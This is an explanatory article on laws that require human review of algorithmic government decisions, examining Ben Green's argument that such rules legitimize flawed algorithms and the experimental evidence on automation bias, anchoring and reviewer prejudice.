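# Human review requirements and the charge that they legitimize flawed algorithms

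## What human review requirements ask for

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must make, approve or be able to reconsider a decision that an algorithm informs. Such rules appear in data protection laws in Europe and many countries elsewhere, in Canadian government policy and in the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers adopted them as a safeguard, but critics say they legitimize flawed algorithms, meaning that they make an algorithm's use legal or publicly acceptable without fixing its faults.

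Suppose a man loses his job and applies for help with his rent. The agency's software compares his form with tax records and past claims and produces a score for how likely the claim is to be false. Because his score is high, the software flags the claim and recommends refusal. An official opens the file, looks at the score and whatever else is on the screen, and either signs the refusal or approves the payment. The software is the algorithm, which can be a statistical model trained on old cases or a list of rules that somebody wrote down. The official is the reviewer, and her decision is an override if she approves the payment despite the recommendation.

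The software can make two kinds of error. A wrongful flag marks a valid claim as suspect and harms the claimant. A missed case is a claim that the software passes but should have stopped. Missed cases lose public money or, where the software screens reports of child abuse, harm children. Officials who see only the flagged files cannot catch missed cases, however careful they are.

Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose the software handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 20 of those 50 has a catch rate of 40%. If she also changes 30 of the 950 correct outputs to wrong ones, her wrongful override rate is only about 3%, but the agency now makes 60 wrong decisions instead of the software's 50.

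The law can put the official at different points in this process. It can require her approval, so that nothing happens to the claim until she signs. It can require that she have discretion, meaning the authority to depart from the score if she disagrees with it. Approval does not guarantee discretion in practice, since an agency could make her sign every refusal and still discourage her from ever changing one. Or the law can require only reconsideration on request, so that the software refuses the claim by itself and a person looks at the file if the claimant asks. By then his rent may be overdue, and if nobody told him that software made the decision, he may not know he can ask for a review.

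### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 documents to find out what governments ask of human reviewers. Green and most lawmakers call this review "human oversight". He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed leads from academic papers and news stories. He also added manuals, policies and court cases on two controversial kinds of US tool: risk scores for criminal defendants, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses when it decides which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. He kept every document that gave an official mandate or guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and grouped them by the principle each one emphasized.

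Twenty of the 41 policies restrict "solely" automated decisions. All twenty are laws or bills, and the best known is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa followed it by prohibiting such decisions by default. Brazil, Uganda and others allow them but protect the people affected. The usual protection is reconsideration on request, and Green finds an explicit right to human intervention in twelve of these laws.

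Another fourteen documents stress human discretion. In a typical case, Allegheny County responded to worries that the screening tool would decide which families to investigate by saying that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". Ten of the fourteen concern the US risk tools and make much the same point, that the score is advice and a professional may reject it.

The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law, for instance, lets agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". The drafters of all seven had noticed that an agency can escape rules on solely automated decisions by hiring someone to approve whatever the software recommends. None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three elements from them. The reviewer must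 have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on its output.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, later gave a sharper definition. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The document states that it does not offer a legal interpretation. The definition would be a demanding legal test, because an agency could not know whether its review was meaningful until it had compared results with and without the reviewer.

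Green's counts should not be read as a complete survey of the world's law. Eleven of the twenty laws on solely automated decisions are the GDPR, the related directive on law enforcement, and national laws that implement the GDPR, so they are hardly independent of one another. Green picked the US risk tools because they were controversial, and some of the documents about them are vendors' manuals with no legal force. The AI Act was still a proposal when he wrote. The three families are more reliable than the counts, and the rules now in force still draw on all three.

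### The rules in force

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view, and contest the decision.

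If the official's signature on the rent claim amounts to real involvement, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK practice written with the law firm Shoosmiths, human review determines whether a decision is "solely automated" under data protection law and is also a compliance task in its own right. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and courts have since ruled on how much a score can influence a decision before Article 22 applies.

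The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. An organization may now use software alone to make most significant decisions, so long as it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. A rule close to the old prohibition still applies to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records, so it would cover a disability claim but probably not an ordinary rent claim.

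The British statute also classifies a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it, but does not define that phrase. Anyone applying it must consider how much the decision relies on profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). With the approval of both Houses, a minister may make regulations specifying that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so the scope of the safeguards can change without a new Act.

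The threshold for human involvement can vary widely even within a single section of an Act, as two provisions for the intelligence services and the police show. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision would not count if an officer could step in but never does. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement, which replaces the suspect's chance to object.

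Canada's requirements for human review depend on the stakes of the decision. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must first assess its system and place it on one of four impact levels, which range from brief and reversible effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. Departments do this with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The directive's text before its June 2025 amendment allows software to decide alone at the two lower levels. At the two upper levels, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the main changes in 2025 concern transparency, the accountability of senior officials, testing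 and consistency with other policies.

Unlike an organization under Article 22, a Canadian department cannot leave the directive's scope by adding a reviewer. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, such as software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial. The other duties, including notice to the client and an explanation of the decision, therefore apply to the rent claim whether or not an official signs it. However, the directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, and it does not cover systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them.

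Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that build AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must enable these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it omits, despite contrary evidence. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

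None of this binds providers yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The wording has not changed, but the article now applies later. In July 2026 the European Union passed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. For systems that fall under EU product safety law, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

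The wait can be even longer for government software already in use. High-risk systems on the market before the new date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, and if such a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and the agencies that use it have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An agency that buys its scoring software in 2027 could run it for about three years before Article 14 applies. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR covers the agency if the decision counts as solely automated.

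### What lawmakers hoped to gain

These rules stem from an old problem in public administration. Green describes it using the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply general policies to particular people. The public expects them to treat like cases alike, which requires fixed rules, but also to respond to each person's circumstances, which requires discretion. Relying more on fixed rules leaves less room for discretion, and officials can use discretion arbitrarily or with prejudice as well as kindly.

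Algorithms appeal to governments as a way to make decisions less arbitrary, since the same inputs give the same score whoever is on duty. Green also cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Canada's directive aims at "more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions", and Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists speed and consistency among the attractions of automated decisions for organizations that handle a lot of data.

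An algorithm cannot respond to a circumstance its designers did not provide for. Suppose the man's claim scored badly because the tax records still show last year's salary. The software registers a mismatch between declared and recorded income, but an official who reads the letter from his former employer learns that he has lost his job. EDPS gives a similar example of a welfare system that should hand a case to a person when it encounters conflicting income records or undocumented hardship.

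Lawmakers expected human review to combine the software's consistency with the official's individual judgment. They also expected the official to catch errors and biases, and to preserve the dignity and due process that people feel they lose when a machine decides about them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights. Allegheny County predicted "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its tool because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

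That prediction depends on workers departing from the score when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right, usually without knowing whether it is right. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do this, and that when official documents do discuss research on people and algorithms, they mostly express reservations, chiefly that people rely on the advice too much.

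## The argument that these requirements legitimize flawed algorithms

If reviewers cannot do what lawmakers expect of them, a review requirement might seem merely useless. Green thinks it does damage. He argues that the promise of a human check persuades people to accept algorithms they should have questioned, and that the algorithms then go on making the same mistakes. He does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

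1. The algorithm has serious faults. It makes many errors, treats some groups unfairly, or ignores circumstances that should affect the decision.
2. A human review requirement makes the algorithm acceptable anyway, because lawmakers, courts and the public expect a person to catch those faults.
3. People cannot reliably catch them.
4. Therefore the requirement lowers scrutiny of the algorithm while the harm remains.

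Suppose a newspaper reports that the rent agency's software keeps flagging people who have just lost their jobs. The agency answers that an official reads every file before refusing anyone, and the city council drops the matter. If the officials sign nearly every refusal, claimants are no better off than before the story ran, and the agency has lost its main reason to repair the software.

Support for the premises is uneven. Premise 1 mostly limits the argument to faulty algorithms, and Green cites cases from courts, schools, policing and welfare to show that there are many of them. He documents premise 3 most thoroughly, with experiments and field studies of how people use algorithmic advice. Premise 2 has the least direct evidence, although the conclusion depends on it just as much. It is a claim about what people believe, but the conclusion also requires the causal claim that without the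 requirement, the algorithm would have faced harder questions or gone unused.

### What "legitimize" can mean

One problem with premise 2 is that "legitimize" can mean legally permitting an algorithm, reassuring the public about it, or shifting reform efforts from it to the reviewer. A critic would need different evidence for each meaning.

Legal permission is the easiest to check, because a critic can read the statute or judgment to see whether the tool's legality depends on the reviewer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), it largely did. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. Green objects that if the court would not have allowed the score without a judge's discretion, it had little evidence for allowing it with that discretion.

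Human review requirements may also reassure the public about an algorithm. The Austrian Public Employment Service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get, praises the algorithm's objectivity and precision. Faced with public concern, it has also called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a human must review. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, points out that the EU's AI Act aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and that lawmakers meant human oversight to build trust as well as reduce risk. A critic therefore has to show that hearing about a reviewer makes people trust the system more, that the reviewer does too little to earn the extra trust, and that people then ask fewer questions.

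Diversion happens when an institution discovers a fault in the algorithm and responds by instructing the reviewer. The *Loomis* court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, and it ordered that warnings accompany the score. Green thinks the court should have examined the tool itself more closely. He argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides before anyone trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He also notes that European and British regulators treat a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. An agency that follows this standard will track how often its staff disagree with the score, but that rate is a poor measure of the score's quality, because a very accurate algorithm should produce few overrides.

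To show that diversion is a general pattern, a researcher would have to compare what agencies with and without reviewers did after learning of a fault. Green gives telling examples but makes no such comparison. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a similar pattern in organizations generally, which can formally keep human oversight while losing the ability to examine the machine's recommendations. The paper presents this as a perspective and does not estimate how common it is.

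### Experiments on public trust

Researchers have tested the reassurance claim directly, usually by describing a decision process to people and asking how legitimate or fair it seems. Waldman and Martin's experiment in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022) is the most useful for Green's argument because they told respondents how often the algorithm was wrong.

The respondents were 294 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read 30 short descriptions of a computer program making a public decision, such as which potholes to fix, which schools get funds, where police patrol, which health services a patient receives or which prisoners get parole. The program's stated error rate ranged from 10% to 50%. In some descriptions the organization hired a professional to oversee the decision, in others it only notified citizens that a program was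 deciding, and in the rest it did neither. For each description, respondents used a slider running from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

The average rating was 8.94 with professional oversight, −3.86 with notice only and −26.39 with neither. A separate group of 305 people gave the same kinds of decisions an average rating of −8.72 when humans made them, so respondents rated algorithms with professional oversight higher than humans deciding without an algorithm.

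In Waldman and Martin's regression, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the algorithm's legitimacy by 10.8 points, while adding a professional overseer raised it by 11.1 points over notice alone. The overseer therefore offset about ten percentage points of error. Notice and an overseer together raised legitimacy by about 34 points compared with neither. On those figures, respondents would rate a program with both that is wrong 40% of the time slightly above a program with neither that is wrong 10% of the time.

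The overseer also mattered most where mistakes do the most damage, the opposite of what Waldman and Martin had predicted. Compared with notice, the overseer added about 19 points for parole and 17 for policing, but only 2 for potholes, which was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that a human presence can make people accept a faulty system, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to accept it. The descriptions gave an error rate without making clear whether the professional would correct some of those errors, and a respondent could reasonably have assumed so. The professional also did not necessarily check each case. Notice alone raised ratings by about 23 points, although it involves no checking, so people seem to reward proper procedure in general and not only human review.

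In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied how much work the human does. Their 1,598 US participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each read about one procedure in three settings (police searches, school admissions and refugee placement) and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Average fairness |
| --- | --- |
| Human always does a separate analysis alongside the algorithm's | 5.20 |
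| Human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| Human usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| Algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

The two middle scores did not differ significantly. All four scores are above the midpoint of the scale, and the top and bottom scores are only about half a point apart, so the effects are modest. Participants' beliefs about each procedure's accuracy explained part of the differences, so some of the reassurance rests on an expectation that is mistaken if premise 3 is true.

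Participants did notice when the human was hardly involved. A reviewer who usually deferred to the algorithm scored only 0.20 points higher than full automation, while one who always did the analysis scored 0.56 points higher. This counts against the idea that any human presence will satisfy the public. But the experimenters told participants how the reviewer worked. A claimant who gets a letter saying that an official decided his case cannot tell whether she studied the file or glanced at the score. An agency could therefore give him a cursory review and still get the trust that people have in a thorough one.

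Other results are mostly similar. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared EU politicians deciding alone, an algorithm deciding alone, and an algorithm suggesting decisions for politicians to pass. Respondents tended to see the algorithm deciding alone as illegitimate. In a medical experiment described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, participants chose repeatedly between imaginary diagnostic visits. A clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, though the AI's performance mattered more. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, the public also reacts less negatively to an AI's mistakes when physicians seem actively involved, which suggests that their involvement can reassure people even after a visible failure.

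There are exceptions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study of about 600 people that found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions made with and without a computer program, and another in which students thought an algorithm was fairer than a human admissions committee.

In-Mind reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that the human reduces its risks, which helps Green's argument. People also expect things of a human that have nothing to do with accuracy. They think a doctor can explain a diagnosis, or that they could persuade her to change it. If even the doctor can't explain the AI's output, or she has no authority to change it, those expectations are false however accurate the diagnosis is.

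So these experiments give decent support for the belief in premise 2, but not for the drop in scrutiny. They measured ratings and choices in hypothetical situations, not whether reassured people complain less or whether reassured legislators order fewer audits.

### Would agencies have used the algorithm anyway?

The causal claim is harder to defend, and some of the evidence against it comes from Green himself. He observes that when governments use algorithms in high-stakes areas such as criminal justice and child welfare, a human usually makes the final decision already. Rules against solely automated decisions therefore have no impact in many of the cases that cause public outcry. Green says this to show how little such rules protect people, but a rule that has no impact on a case also cannot have caused the agency to adopt the tool.

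If no law required review, the rent agency might still have officials sign the refusals, because it has always handled claims that way. In that case, the law changes nothing about how the office works, though the agency can cite it when someone complains. Or the agency might let the software refuse claims by itself, in which case the requirement adds a check, even if a poor one. The requirement is responsible for the algorithm being in use only if the agency would otherwise have dropped the software, or lawmakers would otherwise have banned it or insisted on something better.

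The last possibility is plausible. Several US jurisdictions banned police use of facial recognition, so prohibition was evidently an option, while Washington State chose to allow some uses with human review. If nobody had proposed human review, Washington's legislators might have passed a ban, or they might have passed no law at all, which would have left agencies freer than they are now. Green's survey cannot settle this because it covers only the wording of policies. Earlier drafts, committee debates and the behavior of agencies before and after a new rule would be better evidence.

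*Loomis* is stronger evidence for the causal claim than most statutes are, because the court could have forbidden use of the score but relied on judicial discretion to allow it. The British reform of 2025 is also fairly strong evidence of legal permission, since Parliament included human intervention on request among the safeguards when it relaxed the old prohibition. Neither example shows how many organizations would otherwise have refrained from using algorithms.

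Green could fall back on a more modest claim, that without the review requirement agencies would have used the algorithm anyway but under more pressure to fix it. This is plausible, and it fits the diversion sense of "legitimize" better than the other senses. But the harm would be smaller than the one he describes, and he would still need to show that the requirement reduces the pressure.

### When a tool is unjust even if it is accurate

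Green has a separate argument that does not depend on how well reviewers perform. He thinks that even if they followed the algorithm whenever it was right and overrode it whenever it was wrong or biased, requiring human review would still legitimize some tools that governments should not use.

If a human reviewer discarded every false match from police facial recognition, the police would never arrest someone because the software had confused him with another man. They could still identify people from camera footage, though, and many critics consider that surveillance power itself unjust. Green makes the same point about algorithms that violate human rights or entrench inequality. He thinks better review would make matters worse, because opponents could no longer cite wrongful arrests when arguing against any use of the tool.

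This argument rests on the moral premise that the tool is wrong even when it works, and it doesn't use premise 3. If researchers learned how to train perfect reviewers, the main argument would fail and this one would get stronger. Evidence about reviewers, whether good or bad, will not change the mind of someone who thinks accurate facial recognition is an acceptable way to find suspects. The argument also applies to fewer tools than the main one. Software that correctly spots false rent claims is probably not unjust just because it does this, although some people would object to scoring claimants as potential cheats at all.

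The argument also applies to safeguards other than human review. More accurate software or better cameras would remove the wrongful arrests and make the tool harder to oppose too. Any safeguard that works will legitimize an unjust tool in this way. Green can accept this, because he wants governments to decide whether a use is acceptable before they discuss how to make it safe. But then he is objecting to skipping that decision, and a legislature could make it and still require review of the tools it allows. The argument still depends on the causal premise that a review requirement changes somebody's mind or legal position, since otherwise it legitimizes nothing.

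### A minimum instead of a license

Defenders of review requirements can reply that Green confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one. A law that requires an official's approval for every refusal does not imply that every approved refusal is acceptable. Similarly, building codes require fire exits, but a building that has them still needs other inspections.

This reply works well against premise 2 where the law imposes other duties that still apply when a person reviews the decision, because adding a reviewer then does not make a bad algorithm legal. A Canadian department must assess its system's impact and explain its decisions whether or not an officer signs them. The AI Act requires risk evaluation, documentation and monitoring of high-risk systems as well as human oversight, though those duties do not apply yet.

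The reply is weaker for Article 22 of the GDPR, because an organization that adds genuine human involvement no longer has to provide that article's safeguards, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. The reply also does not address public reassurance. Lawmakers may intend human review as a minimum while the agency's press office presents it as a guarantee, and the experiments suggest that this will reassure people.

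Green explicitly rejects abolishing review and letting the software decide alone. So a defender who shows that review is better than no review has answered the causal premise for agencies that would otherwise automate fully, but has not shown that lawmakers were right to rely on review.

### What else reviewers are for

Another reply concerns the word "because" in premise 2. Green assumes that a requirement makes an algorithm acceptable because a person will catch its faults. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons. They identify nine roles, and one person can fill several at once. The last column below applies premise 3 to each role and shows what remains of the role if the reviewer does not notice the algorithm's errors.

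| Role | What the person is there to do | If she misses the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt the output to the situation, counter bias | The role fails |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency | It may survive, since a breakdown can be easier to see than one bad score |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Her reasons may be wrong |
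| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | It can survive |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Someone is answerable, though perhaps the wrong person |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has acted, or represent human values | The appearance survives |
| Friction | Slow the process down | It survives |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | It survives |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | It largely survives |

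The delay that human review adds is probably the best counterexample to Green. Faulty software can refuse thousands of rent claims overnight. If an official must open and sign each refusal, the fault affects fewer people before a tenant complains or a journalist notices, even if the official never spots an error. The benefit disappears if managers respond by making the official sign faster.

The dignitary role rests on the idea that people are owed a human hearing. A commentary in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead to someone who can understand what it means to go to prison or lose their benefits. A man refused rent support after such a hearing has received something software could not give him, even if the refusal is mistaken. But the commentary also rejects arrangements in which people merely gather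 data for a machine, and it cites a US Supreme Court ruling, *Morgan v. United States*, that whoever hears a case must decide it. An official who signs without reading the claimant's letter has not given him a hearing. The dignity argument therefore supports real hearings, and it counts against token review about as strongly as Green's argument does.

Justification is a more awkward role because the reviewer is supposed to make the decision seem legitimate. According to a summary of *Humans in the Loop*, she gives reasons that make the outcome more acceptable to the person it affects. Reasons are valuable if they are the actual grounds for the decision, because the claimant can then dispute them. If all she has is a score of 87 out of 100, she can only repeat it or invent her own reasons, and inventing reasons would be the kind of legitimizing Green criticizes.

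Together, these roles show that the conclusion does not follow from premise 3. A reviewer who misses errors may still slow the process, hear the claimant and give him someone to talk to, so the requirement may still achieve something. The roles also weaken premise 2, since an official or a voter might accept the algorithm for one of these other reasons. They do not affect premises 1 and 3, and they do little to help lawmakers who promised error correction. The European Commission defended human oversight as a way to reduce risks to safety and rights, so it cannot answer evidence that the risks remain by saying that the process is now slower.

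Crootof and colleagues disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but they agree that regulators often add people carelessly, in ways that set up both the person and the system to fail. They therefore do not offer their list as a defense of current law. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they see something the algorithm does badly, add a human who supposedly does it well, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. The 2021 draft of the AI Act is their example of how not to regulate. They think lawmakers should specify the person's role and then regulate the person and machine as one system, so that the person can perform that role.

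A defender can also challenge the word "reliably" in premise 3. Reviewers do not have to be reliable to be worth having. If the rent official corrects 20 of the software's 50 errors and leaves its correct outputs alone, 20 people are better off, and the critic can conclude only that some of the harm remains. The critic would then have to show that the loss of scrutiny does more harm than the reviewers prevent. Green mentions an evaluation of the Allegheny screening tool in which staff overrode many of its errors, but he regards it as an exception and says that in most studies people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm are wrong.

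## Why reviewers miss algorithmic errors

To correct the rent agency's software, the official has to notice evidence against the score in the file, and then trust that evidence over the score. Experiments mostly support the critics' third premise, that people cannot reliably do this. But reviewers fail in different, sometimes opposite, ways, and in at least one experiment they caught most of the algorithm's errors.

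### Following the software

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An official commits an error of commission if she refuses a benefit claim because the software flagged it, even though a letter in the file from the claimant's former employer supports it. She commits an error of omission if she fails to act because the software gave no alert. For example, she may approve an unflagged claim without opening the payslips and miss a forged one that she might have caught when she had to read every file.

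Expertise only partly protects reviewers from missing an algorithm's errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced radiologists and beginners.

A high rate of agreement with a tool does not prove automation bias, since an accurate tool needs few overrides. EDPS attributes automation bias to police in Durham, England, because they frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. But to show bias, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong and whether people followed them.

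Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray studied London police using live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. According to Green, they found that officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. If 20 of every 100 matches were correct, for example, the officers would have accepted about 60, including at least 40 of the 80 wrong ones, so they would have caught at most half of the errors. They would also have rejected about 40 matches, so they weren't approving everything the system produced. This is one police force and one system, but the officers were doing their real jobs, which is rare in this research. Green connects the same behavior to a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

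Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm. Participants may still have deferred too much to both, in which case the problem is how people treat advice in general and has little to do with machines.

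People can also err in the other direction. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment even when evidence shows the algorithm is more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) names the type of task and the level of automation as signs of which tendency will dominate. A reviewer who distrusts the software will catch some of its errors but will also reject many of its correct outputs.

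### The pull of a score

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep an estimate close to a number they have already seen. If an official reads "87 out of 100" before she opens the file, she may adjust downward from 87 instead of starting from the evidence. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several ways of presenting a risk score, including one that withholds the score until the person has made an estimate.

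They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk. In the "pretrial" setting, 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and in the loans setting 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real cases and gave a risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Green and Chen knew how every case had turned out, so they could grade each prediction with a formula:

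score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of the event for a defendant who then stays out of trouble scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Participants earned more money for higher scores.

| What participants saw | Pretrial | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
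| Profile first, then the prediction after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Profile and prediction, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *Algorithm alone* | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Another group saw the algorithm's prediction filled in as the default answer, and a further group saw it with an explanation. Neither group's results differed significantly from those of people who saw the prediction alone.

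The algorithm helped people, but no group did as well as the algorithm alone. On average, participants lost accuracy when they departed from it, and the groups that copied it most often tended to do best. This happened even though the algorithm was not especially good. Given one defendant who violated the terms of release and one who did not, the pretrial algorithm would rank the violator as riskier about 66% of the time, which is similar to the tools that US courts use.

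Green and Chen's participants could not tell good predictions from bad ones, which is a worrying result for human review. More confident participants did no better, and in some groups did worse. Participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy did not track its actual accuracy. Green and Chen also tested whether people relied on the algorithm more when it did well, and found this in only one of ten combinations of setting and presentation.

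The evidence for anchoring is weaker. People who made their own estimate first did slightly better, as we would expect if anchoring were at work, but practice explains part of this. Even their initial estimates were better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from its predictions in earlier cases. Filling in the algorithm's prediction in advance should have strengthened any anchoring, but it made no significant difference.

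A score can also change how much weight people give to different factors in a decision. In a later experiment by Green and Chen, 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk score made participants deciding on loans more risk-averse, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. Green cites similar effects in simulated decisions by judges and law students. A rent official who sees a fraud score may likewise think more about fraud and less about whether a family is about to lose its home. Counting the software's errors would not reveal this effect.

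### Advice that fits a stereotype

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to counter an algorithm's prejudices, but reviewers have prejudices too. They may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the prediction when it forecast low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the officials more careful, so it's hard to know how civil servants behave in ordinary times.

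*Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a similar asymmetry by race from an earlier pretrial experiment. When the algorithm suggested a higher risk than participants would otherwise have predicted, it influenced their predictions 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants. When it suggested a lower risk, race made little difference. Green and Chen's 2019 study found racial disparities under every way of presenting the prediction that it tested, although that algorithm did not use race as an input.

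In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from an AI programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, in about 55% of cases, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, the professionals showed less gender bias but still discriminated by nationality.

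The Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both can be true, because someone who ignores the advice and chooses by her own preferences may agree with either AI about equally often. But the two descriptions have different implications for fixing the problem. Warning the professionals about the AI might help if they deferred to it too much. It would not help if they mostly ignored the AI and followed their own prejudices, and it could even discourage them from using the fair one.

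### Too little time, information or authority

Some reviewers miss errors because the job gives them no real chance to find any. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research indicating that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on decision software. An official who must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and one phone call to a former employer could take all of that time.

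Information matters at least as much. In Green and Chen's 2019 study, the profiles contained the same facts the algorithm used, plus race and gender in the pretrial setting. Participants had no evidence like the employer's letter, which could show that a particular output was wrong. They could only weigh the same facts differently, and the algorithm weighed them better.

It is also unclear what would count as catching an error in a task like this. If the algorithm gives a defendant a 30% risk of rearrest and he is arrested again, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, because about three in ten such defendants would be rearrested even if the estimate were accurate. No reviewer could have known in advance that he would be one of them. But when software flags a claim because of last year's tax record, a document can prove the flag wrong on the day of the decision. Experiments on risk prediction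 are therefore a harsh test of reviewers and a poor guide to how well the rent official would do with a good file.

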